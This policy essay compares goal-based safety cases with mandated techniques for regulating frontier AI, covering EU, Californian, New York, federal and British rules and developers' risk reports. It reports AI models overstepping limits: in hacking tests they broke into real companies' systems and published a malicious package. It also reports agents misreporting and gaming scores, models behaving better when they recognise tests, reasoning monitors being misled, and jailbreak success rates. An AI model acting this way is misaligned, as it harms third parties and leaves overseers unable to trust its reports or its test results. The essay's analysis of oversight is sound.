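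The rule in the first row comes closer than any other in the Act to simply requiring a result from a frontier developer. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, the ban covers a general-purpose image generator if users could easily and repeatedly make the banned images with it and its safeguards do not reliably stop them. To prevent this, the developer can filter requests, filter the finished images or train the model differently. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. This kind of rule is possible because the harm is specific and anybody can check for it by trying to make the images. Checking whether a model would help somebody build a biological weapon is much harder.

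### The missing standards

The EU intended technical standards to spell out what "appropriate" accuracy means for providers. Under its usual system for product safety, a law states general requirements and the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the technical detail. Providers can ignore these harmonised standards, but if a provider follows standards listed in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities must presume that it has met the requirements those standards cover.

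According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that date and then a second deadline in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The bodies are still working on the rest of the request, which includes accuracy, robustness and risk management. So the first detailed help for providers is mainly about how to organise the company, and much less about how well the product must work.

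By October 2026, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models. It presents the Code of Practice as comparable to a standard, but following the Code does not give a developer the presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules on high-risk systems, less than a week before most of them were due to apply. The amending regulation moved the date for uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products such as lifts to 2 August 2028. Its stated reasons include late standards and guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. According to the regulation, applying the rules before these were in place could have made compliance far more expensive.

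The Ministry of Defence had a similar gap after 2005 but kept its general goals in force. The EU chose to wait instead. This avoids confusing providers, but it leaves job applicants without the protection for another sixteen months.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has only gained time. That is fair for the main duties, because Article 9 will require the same thing in 2027 as it would have in 2026. The delay may help if the standards are ready by then, but the standards bodies have already missed two deadlines.

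The amendment also lets a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the new date keep selling the same model indefinitely without meeting the rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A firm with a weak recruitment tool therefore has a reason to launch it by November 2027 and to avoid redesigning it afterwards, even if a new design would be safer.

Some smaller amendments changed the type of rule. The original Act required companies to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level, so a duty to aim for a result has become a duty to carry out an activity. The Commission also lost its power to impose a single template for monitoring systems already in use. It will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template,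 so that providers can fit the monitoring to their own organisation.

The amendment did not change the four duties in Article 55, but it gave the AI Office supervision of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If a frontier developer sells its own recruitment tool, the office can inspect the developer's premises in the EU, demand access to the tool and bring in outside experts. If the developer refuses, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of the developer's average daily turnover. Another company selling a similar tool built on the same model would normally answer to a national authority.

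### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework has to describe how the developer:

- decides which capabilities could create a catastrophic risk, and tests for them;
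- chooses safeguards and checks whether they are good enough before release;
- uses outside assessors;
- protects unreleased models from theft;
- responds to serious incidents;
- manages the risk from models that it uses only inside the company.

A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must have one of a few listed causes, such as help with biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control.

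SB 53 requires developers to describe their tests but lets them choose which ones to run, so it does not mandate a technique. It does not require an outcome either, because a developer can comply fully and still release a dangerous model. The law therefore fits neither side of the old argument over Def Stan 00-55.

One developer might promise not to release any model that, in a controlled trial, helps novices make real progress towards a biological weapon. Another might promise that its chief executive will consider the test results and weigh them against the benefits of release. If both find that a new model does help novices, and both release it, the first has broken the law, but the second has probably complied, provided that the chief executive did consider the results and the company described its reasoning honestly.

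SB 53 therefore makes precise promises riskier for developers than vague ones. The objection to formal proofs at NATS followed the same logic. The law limits this problem a little by requiring a framework to cover every topic on its list and by barring developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Competitors, journalists and customers can also compare the published frameworks. But a developer may weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

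Still, the California law is useful because it lets the state's attorney general sue a developer for not following its own safety framework. Several companies had published frameworks before the law existed, but they could drop or ignore them without breaking any law specific to AI. British offshore regulators have a similar power over safety cases, but they must also accept each case first, a step California doesn't require for frameworks.

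New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature rewrite it to resemble SB 53. The act creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

| Law | What it requires | Kind of rule | Who judges compliance | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, framework | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | The developer's own plan, made binding | California's attorney general, in court | $1 million per violation |
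| SB 53, incidents | Report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Prescribed activity | Same | Same |
| RAISE, framework | Much the same as SB 53 | The developer's own plan, made binding | The new state office and New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| RAISE, incidents | Report serious incidents within 72 hours | Prescribed activity | Same | Same |

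These penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that SB 53's framework duty covers, and 0.005 per cent for a developer with revenue of $20 billion. The EU's maximum penalty for that developer would be 600 times as high.

New York and California both came close to requiring a result. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of a frontier model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but Hochul's rewrite removed the ban. California's legislature passed a similar ban in 2024 in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 also prescribed a technical capability by requiring that developers be able to shut a model down completely. SB 53 contains neither the ban nor the shutdown requirement.

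The bans might not have worked. A court would have had to decide what level of risk was unreasonable, probably after the harm had happened and without an agreed way to measure the risk. Courts make such judgements about cars and medicines, but with far more accident data. The bans would at least have held developers responsible for the model itself as well as its paperwork.

### The bills in Congress

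The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require licensed independent evaluators, who would have to meet set standards, to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. It would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and RAISE. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

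On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it contained "sensible policies" that Anthropic had been advocating since June.

The draft also relies on outside evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. If they found an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

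Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. SB 53 uses the same figures to decide which risks a developer must write about, but doesn't require the risk to be imminent.

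The word "imminent" could matter a great deal. Suppose evaluators find that a model would help a competent biologist make a dangerous virus in about eight months. If the developer releases it, somebody may start work that week, but nobody will be hurt for months. A judge could reasonably call that risk serious but not imminent.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a procedure in which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order and make its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluators had said. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving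 the model alone.

Safety advocates had several other complaints:

- Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, or for what counts as a safe model. Since the bill would also override state laws, only Congress could tighten the rules.
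- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks that this would probably make it harder to get a court order than it is now.

Bullock's objection is the best supported, because something similar happened in New Zealand, where builders could choose and pay a private certifier. Banning payment by results doesn't remove the incentive, since a developer that dislikes one evaluator's report can hire another the following year. Licences would help if the licensing body could recognise a poor evaluation and was willing to revoke a licence.

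Hashim, writing in an opinion piece, concedes that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It has good provisions on companies' security, and it covers models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. There is also a case for involving a court, because an administration with a grudge against one company could abuse a power to block models. Hashim thinks that Anthropic, which the executive branch has already targeted, wrote the draft largely to protect itself. But a court could guard against such abuse without assuming from the start that the model should be released. For example, the law could require the developer to show the judge why its model was safe enough.

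Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Cimino also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the promise four days after the leak. A better-worded override of state laws would answer Calvin's complaint about state courts, but it would not change who has to prove what in federal court.

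### Britain

Britain, which developed the safety case further than most countries, relies on voluntary arrangements for frontier AI. In July 2024 the government promised a law covering the companies developing the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill by the end of 2025. The government's AI Security Institute tests models before release when developers agree, but it cannot demand access or block a release.

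In Britain, an employer who puts AI-controlled robots in a warehouse must keep the risk to staff as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The Ministry of Defence requires safety evidence for its own AI under JSP 936. But a developer doesn't need a British regulator to accept a safety case for a frontier model before releasing it to the public.

Britain helped obtain one promise stronger than anything in California's SB 53. At a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. The agreement has no penalties. But if a company repeats the promise in the framework it publishes under SB 53, the state's attorney general can enforce it.

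## Could a developer make a convincing safety case for a frontier model today?

A developer can already make a convincing safety case for some narrow claims, for example that a small, weak model would not help somebody build a biological weapon. For the strongest models of 2026, the developer has to argue that the model will behave safely even though it could do serious harm, and the most detailed published attempt does not establish this.

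### Four kinds of argument

The idea of writing safety cases for frontier AI took shape in 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments into four kinds:

- inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe;
- control: it could, but safeguards around it would stop it;
- trustworthiness: it could, but it will behave as its developer intends;
- deference: AI advisers that have earned our trust judge it to be safe.

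The easiest argument comes first, but a developer loses it once the model is capable enough to do the harm.

Later that year, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways an attacker could use the model, picks test tasks to stand in for each, and argues that a model that fails the tasks could not help with the attacks. But if the tasks are harder than anything an attacker needs to do, a model could fail them all and still be useful to the attacker.

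In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues thought developers could already write rudimentary safety cases based on their existing safety frameworks, but that cases for future systems would probably require significant research breakthroughs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), from a British doctoral centre for safe AI, still describes the cases it builds on as theoretical "sketches". It calls for AI researchers to borrow more methods from other safety-critical industries, and its title echoes the "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that Def Stan 00-56 requires.

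### From system cards to risk reports

Developers usually publish a system card with a major model. It describes the tests they ran and the results, but doesn't necessarily argue for a conclusion. In an October 2025 pilot report for Anthropic, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues went further and argued that the risk of the company's deployed models taking harmful actions of their own that led to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

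In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to include regular Risk Reports on all its deployed models. METR has publicly reviewed several of these reports, which makes them a good test of such arguments, although they cover only one company.

The first of them included an inability argument. Anthropic claimed that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents, and its questions were too coarse, to provide much evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

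METR still accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. So a review can catch bad evidence even when the claim is true. This is useful because the same survey might have looked just as reassuring if the claim had been false.

The inability argument was already weakening. That same February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than the company would like. By November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic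 had set.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers models up to 15 July. Its longest argument is about misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic called this risk very low in February.

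The argument has eight claims, which in plainer words are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly.
2. Expected harm from the misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about, and that affects the model's behaviour generally, is very unlikely.
4. Expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low.
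5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or situation-specific misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from the general kind.
7. Anthropic has considered the threats that matter.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

The first claim is about inability, the next three are about trustworthiness, and the fifth and sixth are about control. A developer that could fully establish any one of these would hardly need the others.

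Anthropic supports the third claim with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained these models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they are supposed to support "very unlikely". Combining them this way is reasonable if they would not all mislead for the same reason. But a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could make both the behaviour assessment and much of the experience with earlier models misleading. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

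An outsider would also struggle to refute some of the claims. It is hard to think of records that would disprove the claim that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. In the earlier radar example, by contrast, a few months of records could disprove the provider's claim that its display would be late at most once in 250 hours.

Still, the report explains its reasoning and limitations, so critics can challenge them. It also disclosed an embarrassing gap. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that these filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. A safety case could have described the filters accurately and quoted excellent test results, yet still have been wrong about whether they ran on contractors' chats. SW01 would have called for backing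 evidence that the filters were switched on. For this fault, an inspector with a list of every route into the model would have been more useful than a long argument.

### What 3,000 clean trials would show

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 trials to see whether its model will give dangerous help, and the model never does. The formula for failure-free testing gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. If the model receives a million requests a day, all similar to the trials, there could still be up to about 1,000 failures a day.

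| Trials without a failure | Failure rate they rule out (95% confidence) | Failures still possible at a million requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 300,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 | 10 a day |
| 3 million | Above 1 in a million | 1 a day |
| 1.1 billion | Above 1 in 365 million | 1 a year |

Very few real requests concern weapons, which reduces the number of failures. If one in 10,000 does, a model that receives a million requests a day gets 100 about weapons. Running 3,000 trials on such requests without a failure would still be consistent with one failure every ten days, or about 36 a year.

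A developer can also run three million short trials much more easily than an airline can fly three million hours. But nobody will read three million answers, so another program has to check them. If that program misses half of the failures, 3,000 trials with nothing flagged rule out only failure rates above one in 500.

All these figures assume that real requests come in the same mixture as the test requests. An aircraft's test weather can roughly match the weather it will fly through, but people who want dangerous help look for requests that work. Suppose one wording in a million gets past the safeguards. A random sample of 3,000 wordings has a 99.7 per cent chance of missing it. An attacker who finds it can use it every day and post it online, and the safeguards may then fail almost every time for everyone who reads the post.

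Someone with no skill can succeed by trying enough times. If each attempt had an independent one in 1,000 chance of success, somebody who tried 3,000 times would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security and safety, runs public competitions with prizes for getting round models' safeguards, which provide good evidence of what determined people can do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows that in a November 2026 competition, attempts succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4 per cent of the time against the least resistant. At 0.3 per cent, a thousand independent attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent. People learn from each failure, which makes success more likely, but some requests may be far harder to get answered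 than others, which would make it less likely.

A developer therefore shouldn't offer a failure rate as its main evidence against misuse. It would do better to report how many people tried to misuse the model, with what skills, for how long, and what they managed to extract. This supports a claim such as "ten specialists failed in a month", which an assessor can understand and test with a different team.

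### Tests that the models treated as simulations

Trustworthiness is harder to test than misuse, because the model's behaviour may depend on whether it takes its surroundings to be real. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models, during tests of their hacking ability, had broken into real organisations' systems. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

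Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target, and it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model first concluded that it was working on a copy of the entire internet, and stopped its attack when it realised the systems were real. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in that run, it usually continued the attack.

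Claude Mythos 5, one of the two main subjects of the August report, worried Anthropic most. It opened an account on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described all this as a simulation. Researchers then edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, and ran the model again from there. It still attacked, and stopped only when they gave it unambiguous evidence that the systems were real.

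Anthropic audited the model before release, but says the audit "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. Its testers had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted area. They have now added such an exercise.

The evidence was also difficult to interpret. In July, Anthropic had called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning said they were in a simulation. By September, the company thought the reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, and that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also took the reasoning at face value. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably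 in later tests.

Anthropic then simulated the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so the test can't show what they would do to a real company, and no developer can run the experiment on a real company.

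In these incidents, the models were following instructions to attack something, without the cyber safeguards Anthropic normally adds, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done, so the incidents don't show that Claude is dangerous in ordinary use. But the rate of bad behaviour clearly depends a great deal on the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately switched on internet access. A developer who had tested the model only on ordinary conversation could have run millions of trials without a problem and learned nothing about this behaviour.

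Any assessor of a safety case should also want to know how thoroughly the developer looked for evidence against it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and missed a batch that contained the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

### How far models differ

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, gives an outside measure of one kind of misbehaviour. It records how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks by fooling the scoring system or overstepping a limit instead of doing the work properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked an agent to free some storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

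Across 25 scenarios, the rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) gives 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7.

Google's own models vary almost as widely. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from 12 November, cheated in 18.6 per cent of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon, from 18 November, cheated in 8.0 per cent. An argument that a model is safe because a careful company made it therefore needs evidence about that particular model. The Ministry of Defence put arguments based on the developer's process in the weakest of its four groups for similar reasons.

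Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers can't train a model on them directly, and it tests every model on the same ones. This makes its ranking more trustworthy than figures that each company produces for itself. The absolute risk is still largely unknown. A rate of 0.8 per cent means eight cases of cheating in every 1,000 tasks like these, but nobody knows how closely the 25 scenarios resemble the work that companies give their agents, or how many of those eight cases would do any harm.

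### Who could judge such a case?

Under a goal-based rule, somebody has to recognise a bad argument. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something close to this skill by asking AI models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with Baig and colleagues' estimate of 77 per cent for humans. In Wang's rerun, published in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

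With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40 and 60 per cent nineteen times out of twenty, so even the best model's score may be little more than luck. This weakens the argument from deference, in which AI advisers vouch for the system. Claude's review in the August report may well find mistakes, but it shouldn't count for much as an independent opinion.

The human figure is not very comforting either, since people disagree with the expert label on nearly one pair in four. Judging a safety case differs from judging a research proposal, because a safety case is about one system and comes with evidence. But nobody seems to have measured how well experts judge safety cases, although much the same study was suggested for older industries at the workshop Graydon and Holloway organised in 2014.

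Skilled assessors also need access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it asked for only minor changes. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In the same update, Anthropic says evaluators should have expertise in testing frontier models and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

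METR had better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. METR published its main conclusions about risk and a table of what it could and could not discuss, but readers must take much of the argument on trust. That could be acceptable if a regulator saw the full evidence and could refuse the model. At present, the only outsiders who see that evidence are those the company has given access.

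Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on them. If Cotra is right, licensing more auditors will not help much until researchers can better measure what auditors are supposed to check.

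### What automated driving shows

Engineers already write safety cases for systems that learned their behaviour from data. Under the US standard UL 4600, each automated vehicle needs a safety case, and United Nations negotiators have drafted a regulation on automated driving that is also based on safety cases. UL 4600 takes its definition of a safety case from Def Stan 00-56, as Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out. But under UL 4600 a vehicle is "safe" if its risk meets the safety case's own definition of acceptable, so whoever writes the case has to decide what "safe" means. The EU's Code of Practice gives frontier developers a similar freedom.

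Vehicle makers often define acceptable safety as being safer than a human driver. This standard seems well suited to judging by results, because the police count deaths and insurers count crashes. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, give several reasons why meeting it is necessary but not sufficient.

One problem is that robotaxis had not driven enough miles. Americans drive about 74 million miles for each road death, so a company would need about 220 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its robotaxi is no deadlier than the average car. Robotaxi companies were claiming between one and three million miles each, and they keep changing the software as they add miles.

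The comparison with human drivers is also easy to get wrong. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. Koopman and Widen imagine a self-driving car that is 10 per cent safer than average only because it has automatic emergency braking. Its computer driver could be worse than a person driving the same car, and the overall figure would not show this.

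A fall in total deaths can also hide who gets hurt. If automated cars halved road deaths but everyone they killed was a child getting on or off a school bus, few people would accept them. Real robotaxis have failed in ways that a count of deaths would miss. One tracked the front half of an articulated bus, ignored the back half and drove into it. The San Francisco Fire Department reported 74 occasions when robotaxis got in its way.

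Frontier developers face the same temptation to quote one favourable total. A company might truthfully say that its model prevents more cyberattacks than it assists, because it helps defenders find weaknesses. But a hospital whose records the model helped someone steal would still have been harmed.

A safety case is easier to make for driving than for a frontier model in one important respect, because a robotaxi company can limit its argument to certain streets and weather conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. It then has to show that the car will stay within those limits or stop safely if it cannot. People use a frontier model for tasks as different as writing poetry, running payroll and hacking. A developer could narrow its argument by restricting the model's uses, but it would lose some customers.

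### Should regulators require safety cases now?

The best argument for requiring safety cases now is that developers and regulators need the practice. The Civil Aviation Authority took nearly six years to add guidance on off-the-shelf equipment to SW01, and AI regulators are unlikely to have that long. Early cases will be poor, but reviewers can correct them, as when METR found a miscounted survey answer and an overlooked threat in Anthropic's February report. A requirement would also close the gap in California's law, under which a developer can publish everything it promised without having to say that its model is safe enough.

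However, a regulator that demands a safety case will usually get one, whether or not the evidence exists, as the Nimrod's safety case showed. Leveson's point about confirmation bias applies especially here, because a developer that has spent billions on a model badly wants to believe it is safe. A regulator without the staff to challenge the case would be endorsing the company's opinion.

A requirement could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic found its fourth incident by searching records that no law required it to search. A developer that could lose its approval over such a discovery might search less carefully. A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring developers to search and to report what they find, as the EU and the American states already do for serious incidents.

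On balance, it makes sense to require safety cases now, as long as the regulator can approve only the uses that the evidence supports. It might approve a model for answering questions with its filters on, but refuse to let it work unsupervised for 30 hours with an open internet connection. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

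## Would mandating particular techniques work better for frontier AI?

A regulator who requires safety cases has to recognise bad ones, and few people outside the AI companies have both the skill and the access to do that. Compliance with a mandated technique is easier to check. If the law required a filter on every route into a model, an inspector could test each route, including routes like the contractor chats that Anthropic's filters missed.

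A mandate also sets a minimum standard for careless companies. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, says that the safeguards on every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way, and that protection varied between companies. The time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. So better safeguards exist, and some companies are not using them. A rule requiring them would place little extra burden on the companies that already do.

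Careful companies may even want the rule. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that a developer may hesitate to pay for a safeguard when it can't be sure its competitors will pay too. They propose shared disclosure to solve this, but a mandate would give developers more assurance.

The usual objection is that companies will meet the letter of the rule and no more. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that cut emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. A frontier AI model may also behave better in tests than in use, even if nobody at the company planned it.

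### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for waiting. It proposes that the law start with principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, which is close to a goal-based rule. Regulators and outside auditors would watch how each developer complied, and governments would urgently hire people who could judge the results. As good practice emerged, regulators would turn more of it into specific rules.

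They asked how specific a rule could be for each of nine safety practices on a British government list. They judged that rules on reporting information about models could be quite specific, because governments know roughly what to ask for and companies have reasons to keep it secret. Rules on security controls could be moderately specific. Rules on testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring for misuse and checking training data would be abstract, because nobody yet knew the best way to do these things.

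The argument rests on seven stated assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who disputes them might prefer more rules. They assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, which by their own reasoning calls for either specific rules or close oversight. They choose oversight, but they also assume that regulators have limited expertise. Their choice therefore depends heavily on a further assumption, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible in general, since it is usually easier to spot bad work than to specify how to do it well. But the people who approved the Nimrod's safety case did so without reading it.

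The historical evidence for starting with principles and adding specific requirements later is mixed. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that American nuclear regulators did the reverse, but add that those regulators started out knowing more than the industry because the military had developed the technology. British air traffic software is a better precedent, because the Civil Aviation Authority later added templates and a points table to its objectives. But it intended them for simple equipment such as modems, which hardly changes from one installation to the next. Frontier models may change too quickly for this approach to work.

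*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a later paper on British AI regulation, recommends principles like those Schuett and colleagues suggested, with a regulator free to adapt the rules as the technology changes. Neither paper deals fully with the incentive to delay. Schuett and colleagues would write a specific rule once best practice exists and experts broadly agree. That gives companies the same reason to hold back their best methods that the objector at NATS had with formal proofs.

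### Which mandates would last?

Waiting makes more sense for some requirements than for others. The last column here is a judgement, not a measurement.

| Requirement | Example | What could make it out of date | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Report a serious incident within 15 days | A kind of incident the definition leaves out | Many years |
| Record-keeping | Keep logs of what AI agents do | Logs too large to search, or that omit the reasons for an action | Many years |
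| Security controls | Limit who can copy a model; use multi-factor authentication | New kinds of attack | Several years, with updates |
| Outside testing | Give qualified testers access before release | Little, if the law leaves the choice of tests open | Several years |
| Specified evaluations | Score below a limit on a named test | Better models, or models trained on the test | A year or two |
| Readable reasoning | The model must write out its reasoning in plain language | Better training and new designs | Already in doubt |

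Requirements to report incidents and keep logs should remain useful as techniques change, because they concern what happened, however the developer built the model. Anthropic also used logs to find its fourth break-in.

Security is unusual because governments may know more about it than AI companies do. Schuett and colleagues note that national security agencies have long experience of defending against foreign states, and that some of their knowledge is classified. A regulator could use that knowledge to write fairly detailed rules, although attacks specific to AI are still poorly understood.

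A duty to allow outside testing can remain useful after any particular test becomes outdated, but it depends on testers being available. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of them acted against real people in 2026. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume, after several teams had tightened internet access and added live monitoring. If the law had required a government test before every release, a developer would have had to delay its release or proceed without the test.

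Of the techniques a law might mandate, specific tests go out of date fastest. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, rose from 43.9 per cent in 2020 to 86.4 per cent in 2023 and 90.2 per cent in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting it. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't been trained on the answers can't score much above 93 per cent. If a 2020 law had required extra safeguards for any model scoring over 80 per cent, within five years it would have applied to every leading model and would not have helped the regulator identify the dangerous ones.

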